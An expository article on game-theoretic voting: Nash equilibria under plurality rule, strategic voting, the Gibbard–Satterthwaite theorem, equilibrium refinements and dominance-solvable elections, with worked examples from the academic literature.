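# Nash equilibria in simultaneous voting games, and how they compare with voting one after another

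## What is a voting game, and why would anyone vote against their own preference?

Voting theory is the study of how a group with differing preferences arrives at a single choice. Much of it is about the best way to count a given set of ballots. Game theory also covers how voters decide which ballot to cast. If voters care who wins, and each voter's best ballot depends on what the others do, then an election is a game, meaning that several people each choose an action and the combination determines what everyone gets. The main tool for analysing such games is the Nash equilibrium, a list of ballots, one per voter, from which no voter can get a better result by changing only their own.

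A voter can sometimes get a better result by voting for someone other than their favourite. Conitzer and Walsh give an example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* with three voters and three candidates, a, b and c. Under the plurality rule, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Ties go to the candidate earliest in the alphabet. Voter 3 prefers c to b and b to a, and expects voter 1 to vote for a and voter 2 to vote for b. If voter 3 votes for c, each candidate gets one vote and a wins the tie, which is voter 3's worst result. If voter 3 votes for b instead, b wins by two votes to one.

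A ballot is sincere under plurality if it is a vote for the voter's favourite candidate, and under other rules if it misstates none of the voter's preferences. A strategic ballot is one the voter chooses for its effect on the result, and it can also be sincere. Many authors call casting an insincere strategic ballot "manipulation", a technical term that doesn't imply wrongdoing.

### The parts of the game

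The game has n voters and m candidates, which can be any options on the ballot, such as policies or restaurants. Each voter i submits a ballot. Under plurality, the voter names one candidate, or none if the rules allow abstention. Under other rules, the voter ranks all the candidates or lists the acceptable ones. A profile is the list of everyone's ballots, and a voting rule is a function that assigns a winner, or a set of tied winners, to every possible profile. Each voter i has a payoff u_i(c) for each candidate c, which measures how much i values a victory for c.

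In the basic model, payoffs depend only on who wins. Voters take no pleasure in supporting a favourite who loses, and they don't care about the margin. So a voter has a reason to prefer one ballot to another only when the choice changes the result, in which case the voter is called pivotal.

Ties are rare in real elections, but the way they are broken matters for strategy. A single voter can change a plurality result only when the leading candidates are within two votes of each other, and these are the cases that the tie-breaking rule affects. One convention is to break ties by a fixed order, like the alphabetical order in the example above. Every profile then has a single winner, and a voter's ranking of the candidates is enough to work out which ballot is best.

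The other convention is to draw lots among the tied candidates, and then a voter's ranking may not be enough to determine which outcome they prefer. Suppose a voter prefers a to b to c and can bring about either a certain victory for b or a tie between a and c. Conitzer and Walsh point out that both choices are reasonable. If the voter's utilities for a, b and c are 3, 2 and 0, the victory for b is better, because it is worth 2 and the lottery is worth 1.5 on average. If the utilities are 3, 1 and 0, the lottery is better, because it is still worth 1.5 and the victory for b is worth only 1.

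For this reason Desmedt and Elkind (2018), in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions*, give every voter a utility for each candidate and value a tie at the average over the tied set W:

u_i(W) = (1/|W|) × the sum of u_i(c) over all c in W.

This assumes that voters are risk-neutral. It does not assume that utilities can be compared between voters, and Desmedt and Elkind never add them across voters. The choice of convention can change the results. *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (2014) covers one fixed order and two random methods, and finds that the conditions for equilibrium under the fixed order differ from those under the random methods.

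### Condorcet winners, Condorcet losers and cycles

To judge whether an equilibrium is any good, theorists usually compare its winner with the results of two-way majority votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* has an example with 21 voters:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 7 | a | c | b |
| 7 | b | c | a |
| 6 | c | b | a |

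If everyone votes sincerely under plurality, a wins with 8 votes to 7 for b and 6 for c. Yet 13 of the 21 voters prefer b to a, and 13 prefer c to a. This makes a the Condorcet loser, the candidate who loses every two-way comparison. Candidate c also beats b by 13 to 8, so c is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who wins every two-way comparison. (Both terms come from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician.) Sincere plurality voting therefore elects the Condorcet loser here and puts the Condorcet winner last.

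If one of the six voters in the bottom row switches from c to b, then a and b tie at 8. If ties are broken by lot, that voter gets an even chance of their second choice instead of a certain win for their last, which is better for them whatever their exact utilities. If ties are broken alphabetically, a still wins, and the switch doesn't change the winner unless a second voter also switches.

Some electorates have no Condorcet winner at all. Condorcet found the standard case in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* recounts, and three voters are enough to produce it:

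- Voter 1 prefers a to b to c.
- Voter 2 prefers b to c to a.
- Voter 3 prefers c to a to b.

Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preference forms a cycle. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters would have preferred the same other candidate.

### Nash equilibrium and weak dominance

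A profile of ballots is a pure equilibrium if no voter can get a result they prefer by changing only their own ballot. "Pure" means that no voter randomises.

*PDL as a Multi-Agent Strategy Logic* (2013), a paper on formal languages for strategic reasoning, works through the example of the three voters in the cycle. Each voter gets 2 from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their third. If all vote sincerely and the three-way tie stands, each gets the average, 1. No voter can do better by switching, so sincere voting is an equilibrium. For example, voter 1 could elect b outright by voting for b, but b is also worth 1 to them.

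If alphabetical order now breaks the tie, sincere voting elects a, and voter 2 gets 0. By voting for c instead, voter 2 elects c and gets 1. The resulting ballots, a from voter 1 and c from the other two, form an equilibrium. Voter 1 cannot overturn two votes alone, voter 2 would elect a by voting for anyone else, and voter 3 already has their favourite. Oddly, voter 1 ends up with their worst candidate even though their ranking matches the tie-breaking order exactly.

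Pure equilibria do not always exist. Osborne (2005) illustrates this in *Strategic and extensive games* with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever the two choose, the loser would rather have chosen differently. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. In this mixed equilibrium, each player picks a probability for each action, and no player can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own probabilities. In matching pennies, both players choose each side half the time.

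Desmedt and Elkind call mixed strategies "rather unnatural" for voting and study only pure ones. A voter who randomises between two ballots must be indifferent between them, and so has no reason to use the exact odds that the equilibrium requires. Osborne summarises a partial answer from the game theorist John Harsanyi. If each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that the others can't observe, then players with definite best choices will look, from outside, as though they were randomising.

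A second doubt, which applies to pure equilibria too, is whether voters would correctly expect each other's ballots. On Osborne's interpretation, people learn what to expect by playing the same game many times against changing opponents. Neither a one-off referendum nor a committee of the same five people fits this interpretation very well.

Weak dominance requires no such expectations. A ballot is weakly dominated if some other ballot is never worse for the voter and is sometimes better. Under plurality, a vote for one's least-liked candidate is weakly dominated by a vote for one's favourite, so with only two candidates everyone should vote sincerely. With three or more candidates, weak dominance rules out much less. Osborne (2025), in *Models in Political Economy*, proves that if there are at least four voters, a vote for any candidate other than the voter's last choice is not weakly dominated.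 Such a vote is the best one when that candidate is tied with the voter's last choice and everyone else is too far behind to win.

### What voters know when they vote

So far each voter has known the others' preferences, which is plausible for a small committee but much less so for a national electorate. With private information, each voter knows something that the others don't. This may be their own ranking or evidence about a question of fact, as when jurors form different impressions of the same witness. Theorists model this as a Bayesian game. Each voter has a type, which represents what that voter privately knows, and beliefs about how likely the other voters' types are. A strategy assigns a ballot to every type the voter might have. In equilibrium, each type's ballot is best on average, given the other voters' strategies.

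In simultaneous voting, voters cast their ballots without knowing anyone else's, even if they all know each other's rankings. Osborne (2005) notes that the model has no time dimension; each player commits to an action before learning what the others have done. Someone who posts a ballot three weeks early and someone who votes a minute before the polls close are therefore voting simultaneously, provided that no one publishes a count in between. Senators answering a roll call are voting sequentially, even if only seconds apart, because each can hear the votes already cast.

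"Sequential voting", the opposite of simultaneous voting, has two easily confused meanings in the literature. Desmedt and Elkind use it for elections in which people vote in a fixed order and each voter sees all earlier ballots. Their examples are roll calls in the US Congress and American primaries, which are spread over months. We call this voter-by-voter voting. Voters then have far more to plan for. With three candidates and no abstention, a voter in a simultaneous election has three possible ballots. The third voter in a sequence may face any of nine combinations of earlier ballots and needs a reply to each, which makes 3⁹ = 19,683 possible plans.

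Osborne describes "sequential pairwise voting", a form of stage-by-stage voting in which the group votes on one pair of candidates, then on the winner against another candidate. Everyone votes simultaneously at each stage. Suppose the three voters in the cycle choose first between a and b, then between the winner and c. If all vote sincerely, a beats b and then loses to c. Voter 1, who likes c least, can foresee this and vote for b in the first round. Then b wins that round and beats c, so voter 1 gets their second choice instead of their third.

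### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

No voting rule can make sincere voting safe, so the problem extends beyond the particular rules in these examples. Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson (whose method of eliminating dominated ballots comes up later) conjectured this in 1961. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently, in 1973 and 1975.

The theorem concerns rules that take a ranking from each voter. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no voter, whatever their true ranking and whatever the others submit, can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false one. It is a dictatorship if there is one fixed voter whose top-ranked candidate always wins. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) has a compact statement, which comes to this. Suppose that:

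- there are at least three candidates;
- voters may submit any strict ranking of them;
- the rule selects exactly one winner for every profile; and
- every candidate wins under at least one profile.

Then the rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is a dictatorship.

Plurality with a fixed tie-breaking order meets all four conditions, since each voter's ranking determines a vote for their top choice. It is not a dictatorship, so a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

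Osborne's proof uses Arrow's impossibility theorem, an earlier result about combining individual rankings into a group ranking. The proof starts with a strategy-proof rule that elects any candidate whom all voters rank first. For each pair of candidates x and y, it moves both to the top of every voter's ranking, keeping each voter's order of the two. Strategy-proofness guarantees that the rule then elects x or y, and the proof places the winner above the other in a group ranking. These pairwise comparisons are consistent, and the resulting ranking has two properties. It places x above y if every voter does, and its order of x and y depends only on how individual voters order those two. Arrow showed that with three or more candidates, the only group rankings with both properties copy a single voter's ranking. That voter's favourite must therefore also win under the original rule.

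Some voting rules are strategy-proof when the conditions are relaxed. Majority rule is strategy-proof with two candidates and an odd number of voters. Asking voters for their favourites and choosing the median is also strategy-proof if the candidates lie on a line, such as levels of spending, and each voter likes them less the further they are from that voter's favourite point. A voter who wants less spending than the median can raise the result by lying, but can't lower it.

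Choosing the winner partly at random removes the incentive to vote strategically only in limited cases. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) showed that the strategy-proof rules of this type are all lotteries over two kinds of rule: those in which only one voter's ballot counts, and those in which only two candidates can win. Drawing a voter at random and electing their favourite is strategy-proof, but plurality with ties settled by lot is not.

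Changing what goes on the ballot does not help either. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved a more general theorem that covers any procedure without chance, whether or not the ballots are rankings. Apart from trivial cases, no such procedure can guarantee every voter a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. The analysis of elections therefore needs an equilibrium concept, because a voter's best ballot can depend on how the others vote.

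The theorem establishes only that some voter can gain by misreporting under some combination of voters' preferences, and such combinations might be very rare. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that, with three candidates, if a rule is far from being a dictatorship and far from having only two possible winners, even a random misreport by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability.

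The larger gap is that the theorem covers only one voter who votes untruthfully while the other ballots stay fixed, so it doesn't predict what happens when everyone is strategic. In the 21-voter example, if all six of c's supporters vote for b, then b wins by 13 to 8, and no single voter can change the winner. If instead the seven voters who rank a first and c second vote for c, then c wins with 13 votes, and again no single voter can change the winner. Both voting profiles are Nash equilibria, so the same election with the same preferences can have equilibria with different winners.

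## Why can almost any candidate win in a Nash equilibrium?

The 21-voter election has equilibria in which b wins and others in which c wins. Candidate a can also win in equilibrium, even though 13 of the 21 voters rank a last. If everyone votes for a, no voter can change the winner alone, so no one gains by switching.

The same is true of any candidate z in any plurality election with three or more voters. Suppose that everyone votes for z. If one voter switches to another candidate, that candidate has one vote and z still has at least two, so z wins anyway. No voter can change the result, so no voter can improve it, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium. The argument makes no use of anyone's preferences, so it holds even if every voter ranks z last. (It fails with two voters, because a switch then produces a tie.)

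Dhillon and Lockwood (1999), in *When are Plurality Rule Voting Games Dominance-Solvable?*, trace the problem to the fact that Nash equilibrium requires voters' beliefs to be consistent with each other but not to be sensible. Each voter votes for z because they expect the others to, and they are right.

### Counting the equilibria

A profile doesn't have to be unanimous to be an equilibrium. One voter can cut the leader's lead by at most two votes, by switching from the leader to the runner-up. If the lead is three or more, the leader still wins, so the profile is an equilibrium whatever the voters' preferences. If the lead is two, this switch produces a tie, so the profile is an equilibrium only if none of the leader's voters would prefer a tie to the leader winning.

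With five voters, three candidates and no abstention, there are 3⁵ = 243 profiles:

| Split of the votes | Lead | Number of profiles | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0-0 | 5 | 3 | Always |
| 4-1-0 | 3 | 30 | Always |
| 3-1-1 | 2 | 60 | Depends on preferences and tie-breaking |
| 3-2-0 | 1 | 60 | Depends on preferences and tie-breaking |
| 2-2-1 | 0 | 90 | Depends on preferences and tie-breaking |

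The second row has 30 profiles because any of the three candidates can lead, either of the other two can be the runner-up, and any of the five voters can be the lone dissenter. Adding the three unanimous profiles, at least 33 of the 243 profiles are equilibria for every set of preferences, and each candidate wins 11 of them.

Those 33 profiles are 14% of the total. With ten voters, 12,303 of the 59,049 profiles (21%) have a lead of at least three, and in a very large electorate nearly all profiles do. Nash equilibrium therefore restricts what can happen only when the result is close, so it rules out almost nothing in a national election.

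### Removing dominated ballots

In a lopsided election, no single vote can change the result, so voters are indifferent between all their ballots, and any choice they make is consistent with Nash equilibrium. Eliminating weakly dominated ballots narrows the possibilities by comparing ballots in cases where the vote would matter. With two candidates, only sincere votes remain, so the majority's candidate wins.

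Removing dominated votes achieves much less with three candidates, because with four or more voters it removes only votes for a voter's last choice. It can remove more when there are only three voters and ties are broken by lot, as Dhillon and Lockwood show. Suppose a voter prefers x to y to z. This voter can change the result only if the other two vote for different candidates. If those candidates are y and z, a vote for y elects y, while a vote for x produces a three-way tie. In the other two cases, a vote for x is better. So a vote for y is dominated if the voter likes the three-way lottery at least as much as y. This is true with utilities of 3, 1 and 0, where the lottery is worth 4/3 and y is worth 1, but not with utilities of 3, 2 and 0.

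To see how little this rules out in larger groups, suppose that all five voters in the table above prefer x to y to z. Nobody votes for z any more, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 profiles. Of these, 22 are equilibria. Sixteen elect x, but the other six elect y, even though every voter prefers x. In those six, y has four or five votes, so no voter can elect x alone. (Voters who also assume that nobody else will vote for z can rule these six out, and the next section takes up that kind of reasoning.)

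Dhillon and Lockwood illustrate the general problem using an example with six voters whose majority preferences form a cycle. The last three columns show the ballots in three equilibria.

| Voters | Ranking | Ballots when x wins | Ballots when y wins | Ballots when z wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x, y, z | x | y | x |
| 3 and 4 | y, z, x | y | y | z |
| 5 and 6 | z, x, y | x | z | z |

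Each winner gets four votes to the runner-up's two, and nobody votes for their last choice. In the equilibrium that elects x, voters 5 and 6 would rather have z, but if one of them switches to z, x still wins with three votes. If one of them switches to y, x and y tie, which is worse for them because they like y least. Voters 1 and 2 already have their favourite, and voters 3 and 4 cannot stop x. The other two equilibria work the same way.

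The three equilibria differ in which two candidates the voters treat as the serious contenders. Everyone votes for whichever of those two they prefer, and the majority's choice wins. But neither the voters' preferences nor the voting rules determine which two candidates those are.

This makes it possible to elect almost any candidate. Suppose there are at least four voters and a majority prefers x to some other candidate y. If everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer, x wins and nobody has voted for their last choice. This is an equilibrium because switching by one of x's supporters could only help y, and none of y's supporters could get a better result by switching. If x ties with y head-to-head, the same method gives x an even chance of winning when ties are broken by lot. The method fails only if x loses head-to-head to every other candidate, which makes x the Condorcet loser.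 (Some authors say "strict Condorcet loser", to exclude candidates who tie in some comparisons.) An election has at most one such candidate, so removing dominated ballots can exclude at most one.

In the 21-voter election, Nash equilibrium does rule out candidate a if a random draw breaks ties. Thirteen voters rank a last, so a can get at most eight votes. Whenever eight votes are enough for a to win or tie, one of the thirteen can do better by switching to the stronger of b and c. Either b or c can still win.

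### Trembling-hand perfection

Another way to deal with indifferent voters is to give every ballot some chance of mattering. The German game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed a general method of this kind in 1975, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He was concerned with games in which players move in turn, where an equilibrium can include a foolish reply to a move that nobody will make. He supposed that players occasionally make mistakes, as if their hands trembled, so that every move has some chance of occurring.

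In an election, the method assumes that each voter has a small probability of casting each ballot by mistake. A profile is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of the election with these mistakes as the probabilities shrink towards zero. This only has to hold for one pattern of mistakes, and that pattern can make some voters more prone to error than others and some errors much more likely than others.

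A weakly dominated ballot cannot pass this test, because mistakes give a positive probability to every situation in which the dominating ballot does better. Obraztsova, Rabinovich and colleagues give a simple example in *Trembling Hand Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (2016). Three voters all value a at 1 and b at 0, but all intend to vote for b. Each votes for a by mistake with probability ε. For any one voter, the other two split their votes with probability 2ε(1 − ε), and that voter's ballot then decides the election. Switching from b to a therefore raises the voter's expected payoff by 2ε(1 − ε), which is tiny but positive, and never leaves the voter worse off.

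*Sophisticated voting and equilibrium refinements under plurality rule* (De Sinopoli, 2000) shows that with more candidates, the test can exclude at most one of them, whatever the voters' preferences. As Dhillon and Lockwood state the result, if there are more than four voters, every candidate except a strict Condorcet loser wins with probability at least one half in some perfect equilibrium.

To see why, suppose that everyone votes for whichever of x and y they prefer, as in the six-voter example. Selten's definition requires only that some pattern of mistakes supports the equilibrium, so we can assume that voters who make a mistake nearly always vote for y instead of x, or x instead of y. A ballot that changes the result then almost certainly decides between x and y. Each voter therefore does best by voting for whichever of the two they prefer, as they already were, and their belief that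 x and y are the contenders looks justified.

### When all mistakes are equally likely

Obraztsova and colleagues use a stricter definition that doesn't allow such convenient mistakes. A voter who slips is equally likely to vote for each of the other candidates, and all voters slip at the same rate. Each voter's intended ballot must be best whenever the error rate is small enough. Voters then care most about the situations that take the fewest mistakes to produce, because when mistakes are rare, two are much more likely than three.

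This does rule out some equilibria. With an even number of voters, all of them can vote for the same candidate in equilibrium only if they all rank that candidate first. Suppose that six voters all prefer x to y to z and all intend to vote for y. If two of them slip and vote for x, any one of the other four can turn a 4-2 win for y into a tie by switching to x. No other pair of slips gives a voter a reason to stay with y, so everyone wants to switch to x.

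With five voters, however, unanimity on y can survive. Say that each voter values x at 10, y at 9 and z at 0. A voter who considers switching to x must think about two slips among the other four:

- If both go to x, the switch elects x instead of y, a gain of 1.
- If both go to z, the switch turns a win for y into a tie between y and z, a loss of 4.5.
- If one goes to each, the switch produces a tie between x and y, a gain of 0.5.

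The third case is twice as likely as either of the others, but the loss in the second still outweighs the gains. So all five stick with y, although they all prefer x.

The stricter definition still allows many different candidates to win. Obraztsova and colleagues prove that candidate a can be the sole winner whenever a majority prefers a to some candidate c and at least three voters prefer c to a. In the equilibrium they construct, only a and c receive votes. Three votes for c are enough to ensure that c could catch up with a after fewer slips than a candidate with no votes would need, so voters focus on the contest between a and c. (The theorem rules out certain exact coincidences in a voter's utilities, which almost never occur if utilities are drawn at random.) In a large electorate, most candidates will meet the condition.

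In some small electorates, on the other hand, the stricter definition leaves no equilibrium at all. The example in the paper has nine voters and six candidates:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| 1 | b, c, d, a, e, f |
| 1 | f, e, a, d, c, b |
| 1 | c, b, d, e, f, a |

Each voter values their first choice at 100 and the rest at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. A long case analysis shows that no profile passes the test.

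Best replies can lead the voters in a circle. At first, the six like-minded voters vote for a, and the other three vote for their own favourites, b, f and c. The supporter of b does better by switching to c, which already has a vote and so would need fewer slips to catch a. Now that c has two votes, the supporter of f, who prefers a to c, switches to a to protect a's lead. Both b and c would then need at least three slips to catch up, so the supporter of b, who values b far above c, goes back to b. With b and c on one vote each, a no longer needs protecting, so the supporter of f goes back to f, which returns all the votes to where they started.

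This is compatible with Selten's proof that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided that players don't forget what they knew or did earlier. A simultaneous election meets these conditions, but Selten's theorem concerns a broader class of equilibria. It lets players randomise and allows any pattern of mistakes, whereas Obraztsova and colleagues consider only pure ballots and equal mistakes.

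Relaxing either restriction brings an equilibrium back. If voters may randomise, the election with equally likely mistakes has an equilibrium at every rate of error, and these equilibria have a limit as the rate shrinks. If some mistakes may be more likely than others, voters don't need to randomise. Seven of the nine voters prefer a to b, so if everyone votes for whichever of the two they prefer, and most mistakes are votes for the other of the two, the recipe above gives a pure equilibrium that is perfect in Selten's sense.

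Obraztsova and colleagues also study how hard these equilibria are to find. A single voter can quickly work out a best reply to the other voters' ballots, again barring exact coincidences in the utilities. But deciding whether a given candidate can be among the winners in some equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every election, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The paper leaves open whether there is a fast way to tell if an election has any such equilibrium.

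### Proper equilibria and Mertens stability

Roger Myerson's "proper equilibrium" replaces the assumption that all mistakes are equally likely with a more reasonable one, that voters are much less likely to make a mistake that hurts them a lot than one that hurts them a little. De Sinopoli finds that this rules out some perfect equilibria of plurality elections. However, some outcomes of proper equilibria disappear once voters repeatedly rule out dominated ballots, so he favours a more demanding concept that Jean-François Mertens introduced in 1989.

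Mertens' solution is a set of equilibria, and a game may have several such "stable sets". The full definition is technical, but De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and Pimienta (2015), in *On stable outcomes of approval, plurality, and negative plurality games*, need only three of its properties:

- Every game has a stable set.
- Each stable set is connected, meaning roughly that it is all in one piece, and contains only equilibria without dominated strategies.
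- If one deletes a dominated strategy from the game, every stable set of the original game contains a stable set of the smaller game.

For almost all utilities, a plurality election has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes, where an outcome is a list of each candidate's chance of winning. Outcomes can't jump within a connected set of equilibria, so all the equilibria in a stable set have the same outcome. By the third property, if repeatedly removing dominated ballots leads to one outcome, every stable set contains an equilibrium with that outcome, so it is the only stable outcome. Proper equilibrium does not guarantee this. De Sinopoli's *Strategic stability and non cooperative voting games* gives examples in which the outcome of a proper equilibrium belongs to no stable set.

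Stability still does not guarantee a good winner. De Sinopoli finds elections in which the stable outcome does not elect the Condorcet winner, even with many voters. De Sinopoli and colleagues describe a more extreme case. An even number of voters, at least four, all rank a first. Half rank b second and c last, and the other half rank c second and b last. In one equilibrium, the first half vote for b and the second half vote for c, so b and c tie and a gets no votes.

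This equilibrium is much more robust than the one in which everyone votes for z, where no single ballot can change the result. Here, if one of b's voters switches to a, c wins outright, which is the worst result for that voter. Any change would leave the voter who makes it strictly worse off, so nobody has a reason to switch even if there is a small enough chance that others make mistakes. The equilibrium is therefore trembling-hand perfect and proper, and it forms a stable set by itself. The voters could all get their first choice by switching to a together, but these concepts consider only what a voter can gain by switching alone.

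## What is left when voters rule out each other's dominated ballots?

Removing dominated ballots once leaves nearly every candidate able to win, but voters who know each other's preferences can go further. If everyone knows that nobody will cast a dominated ballot, some of the remaining ballots may become dominated too, because the situations in which they were useful can no longer arise. Voters can rule those out as well, and continue until no dominated ballots remain.

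In *Theory of voting* (1969), Farquharson called this "sophisticated voting" and called a game "determinate" if sophisticated voting leads to a single outcome. Most authors now call such a game dominance-solvable.

Here is an example with seven voters:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | x | z |
| 2 | z | y | x |

If everyone votes sincerely under plurality, x wins with three votes to two each for y and z. Now suppose voters reason about each other. In the first round of elimination, everyone rules out voting for their last choice. Five of the seven voters rank z last, so z can get at most two votes. Those five will vote for x or y, so one of the two will get at least three votes, and z cannot win or tie.

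In the second round, a vote for z is therefore wasted. The two voters who like z best can only influence the contest between x and y, so they vote for y, which they prefer to x. The other five also vote for whichever of the two they prefer, and y wins by four votes to three.

Removing dominated ballots only once would leave an equilibrium in which everyone votes for whichever of x and z they prefer, and x wins 5-2. The second round of removal rules out this equilibrium because voters can work out that z is not a serious contender.

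In many games, the result depends on the order in which one removes weakly dominated strategies. Dhillon and Lockwood avoid this problem by assuming that no voter is indifferent between two sets of tied winners.

### How much agreement is enough?

Dhillon and Lockwood prove that a three-candidate plurality election is dominance-solvable whenever more than two-thirds of the voters agree that the same candidate, z, is worst. After the first round of eliminating dominated ballots, fewer than a third of the voters might still vote for z. The leading candidate always has at least a third of the votes, so z cannot win or tie for first. Everyone then votes for whichever of the other two they prefer.

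If exactly two-thirds of voters rank z last, z can still reach a three-way tie, but only if all the other voters vote for z. Any of them who ranks z second would rather elect their favourite outright than create that tie, so elimination can continue. Elimination may stop if they all rank z first.

The 21-voter election from earlier narrowly misses the condition. Thirteen voters, or 62%, rank a last. If the other eight all vote for a and the thirteen split 7-6 between b and c, a wins. Every voter's first and second choices are each the best vote in some situation that could still arise, so elimination stops after one round. If two of a's eight supporters had ranked a last instead, a could have got at most six votes, and everyone could have ruled a out.

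In large electorates, the condition is very nearly necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose the electorate grows while the share of voters with each ranking stays the same, and the largest group that agrees on the worst candidate is not exactly two-thirds of the voters. Once the electorate is large enough, the election is dominance-solvable if and only if that group is more than two-thirds of the voters.

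Small electorates have a few exceptions. Suppose that three of five voters rank x over y over z, a fourth ranks x over z over y, and the fifth ranks z over x over y. Only 60% rank z last. But after the first round of elimination, z can get at most two votes, and the fourth voter does at least as well by voting for x, whichever remaining ballots the others cast. Then z can get only one vote, so the fifth voter also rules out voting for z, and x wins. If the fourth voter's favourite were z instead, elimination would stop after the first round.

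If each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, the probability that enough voters agree is 33% with four voters, 14% with seven, 6% with ten and 0.3% with twenty, according to Dhillon and Lockwood. In a large random electorate, about a third of the voters rank each candidate last, which is far too few. They suggest treating these figures as lower bounds, because real voters' preferences are correlated, which tends to make agreement more likely.

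### More than three candidates

With k candidates, it is enough that more than (k − 1)/k of the voters agree on the worst, more than (k − 2)/(k − 1) agree on the worst of those remaining, and so on until only two are left. The threshold rises with k because the leader may have as little as 1/k of the votes. With ten candidates, this condition requires more than 90% of voters to agree on the first one to remove.

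Dhillon and Lockwood give an example with five voters and four candidates:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | x, w, y, z |
| 1 | w, x, y, z |
| 1 | w, y, x, z |
| 1 | z, w, x, y |

Four of the five voters rank z last, which is more than three-quarters. Once z is eliminated, four of the five rank y last, which is more than two-thirds. That leaves w and x, and w beats x by three votes to two.

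### Does the Condorcet winner win?

When voters agree enough at every step, the result is the Condorcet winner. A majority ranks each removed candidate below all those who remain, so the final winner would beat every removed candidate head-to-head, as well as the last opponent. (With an even number of voters, the last two may tie, and then neither loses a two-way comparison to anyone.)

An election can have a Condorcet winner without being dominance-solvable. In the 21-voter election, for example, candidate c is the Condorcet winner, but elimination stops after one round. But Dhillon and Lockwood show that every dominance-solvable election with three candidates and at least four voters has a Condorcet winner. They conjecture that the Condorcet winner always wins such an election, but prove it only for electorates multiplied up enough in the way described above.

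Committees of three can produce a different result. Suppose voter 1 ranks x over z over y, voter 2 ranks z over x over y, and voter 3 ranks y over z over x. The Condorcet winner is z. If a lottery breaks ties, and voters 1 and 3 prefer a three-way lottery to their second choice, then voting for anyone but their favourite is dominated for each of them. Voter 2 can therefore predict one vote for x and one for y. A vote for z would produce a three-way tie, while a vote for x would elect x. If voter 2 prefers x to the lottery, x wins, even though voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x.

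### Other scoring rules

*Scoring rule voting games and dominance solvability* (Buenrostro, Dhillon and Vida, 2013) extends this approach to other rules in which ballots award points. With three candidates, a ballot gives 1 point to one candidate, s points to another and 0 to the third. The value of s is 0 under plurality and 1/2 under the Borda rule. Under approval voting, where voters can support as many candidates as they like, each voter chooses whether s is 0 or 1.

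An earlier version of the work, Buenrostro and Dhillon (2003), *Scoring Rule Voting Games and Dominance Solvability*, has a formula for fixed values of s below 1/2. The election is dominance-solvable if the share of voters who rank the same candidate last is greater than

(2 − s) / (3(1 − s)).

This is two-thirds for plurality and seven-ninths when s is 1/4, and it approaches 1 as s approaches 1/2. It rises because voters can use the s points to hold back a rival. Someone who ranks x over y over z may give 1 point to x, s points to z and none to y. Even a candidate whom most voters rank last can therefore collect a lot of points, so ruling that candidate out takes more agreement.

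Under the Borda rule, the sufficient condition is that all voters agree on the worst candidate, with a further condition if the number of voters is even. When s is more than 1/2, the conditions concern agreement on the best candidate instead. Approval voting performs best of the rules compared, which Buenrostro and Dhillon attribute to the freedom it gives voters in filling in their ballots.

Buenrostro and colleagues find that the solutions under plurality, approval voting and the Borda rule are Condorcet winners whenever their sufficient conditions hold. The earlier version also covers negative plurality, in which each voter votes against one candidate. Under that rule, the Condorcet winner can lose even when the conditions hold.

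### Would voters really reason this way?

Each round of elimination requires voters to reason one step further about what others will do. Buenrostro and Dhillon, citing experiments by Ho, Camerer and Weigelt, report that people rarely choose dominated strategies but usually stop after one to three rounds of elimination. The seven-voter example needs only two rounds, so voters could manage it, but an election with many candidates may need too many. Evidence from voting itself is less favourable. In *Tacit co-operation in three-alternative non-cooperative voting games*, Felsenthal, Rapoport and Maoz (1988) tested Farquharson's model on plurality elections with known preferences and no communication, and found it inadequate.

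Another problem with the procedure is that its later steps seem to undermine the reason for the first. In the seven-voter example, five voters rule out voting for z because it might help z win. It then follows that z cannot win, in which case a vote for z would have been harmless.

Dhillon and Lockwood point to a defence by Uday Rajan, in which voters think others could make mistakes but are infinitely more likely to cast a best ballot than any other. The five voters then still have a reason to avoid z, since z could win after enough mistakes, but everyone can ignore z when a more likely contest is at stake.

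### The chairman's paradox

Farquharson also noticed that extra voting power can hurt the person who has it. Take the three-voter cycle from earlier, with voter 1 as the chair of a committee:

- The chair prefers a to b to c.
- Member 2 prefers b to c to a.
- Member 3 prefers c to a to b.

Each of the three voters, one of whom is the chair, has one vote. If all three vote for different candidates, the candidate the chair voted for wins. Sophisticated voting elects c, the chair's last choice, even though this rule seems to favour the chair.

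If the other two members agree, the chair's vote makes no difference. If they disagree, whichever candidate the chair votes for wins. So the chair can never do better than voting for a. In the same round, members 2 and 3 rule out voting for their last choices, which leaves member 2 with b or c and member 3 with c or a.

Member 2 now knows that the chair will vote for a and that member 3 will not vote for b. So b cannot win, and member 2 can stop a only by voting for c. Member 3 also votes for c, their favourite, and c wins by two votes to one.

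The chair could do better without the casting vote. Suppose a lottery breaks ties instead, and all three members prefer a three-way lottery to their second choice. Each member then votes for their favourite, and the chair has a one-in-three chance of getting *a*, whereas with the casting vote *c* is certain to win.

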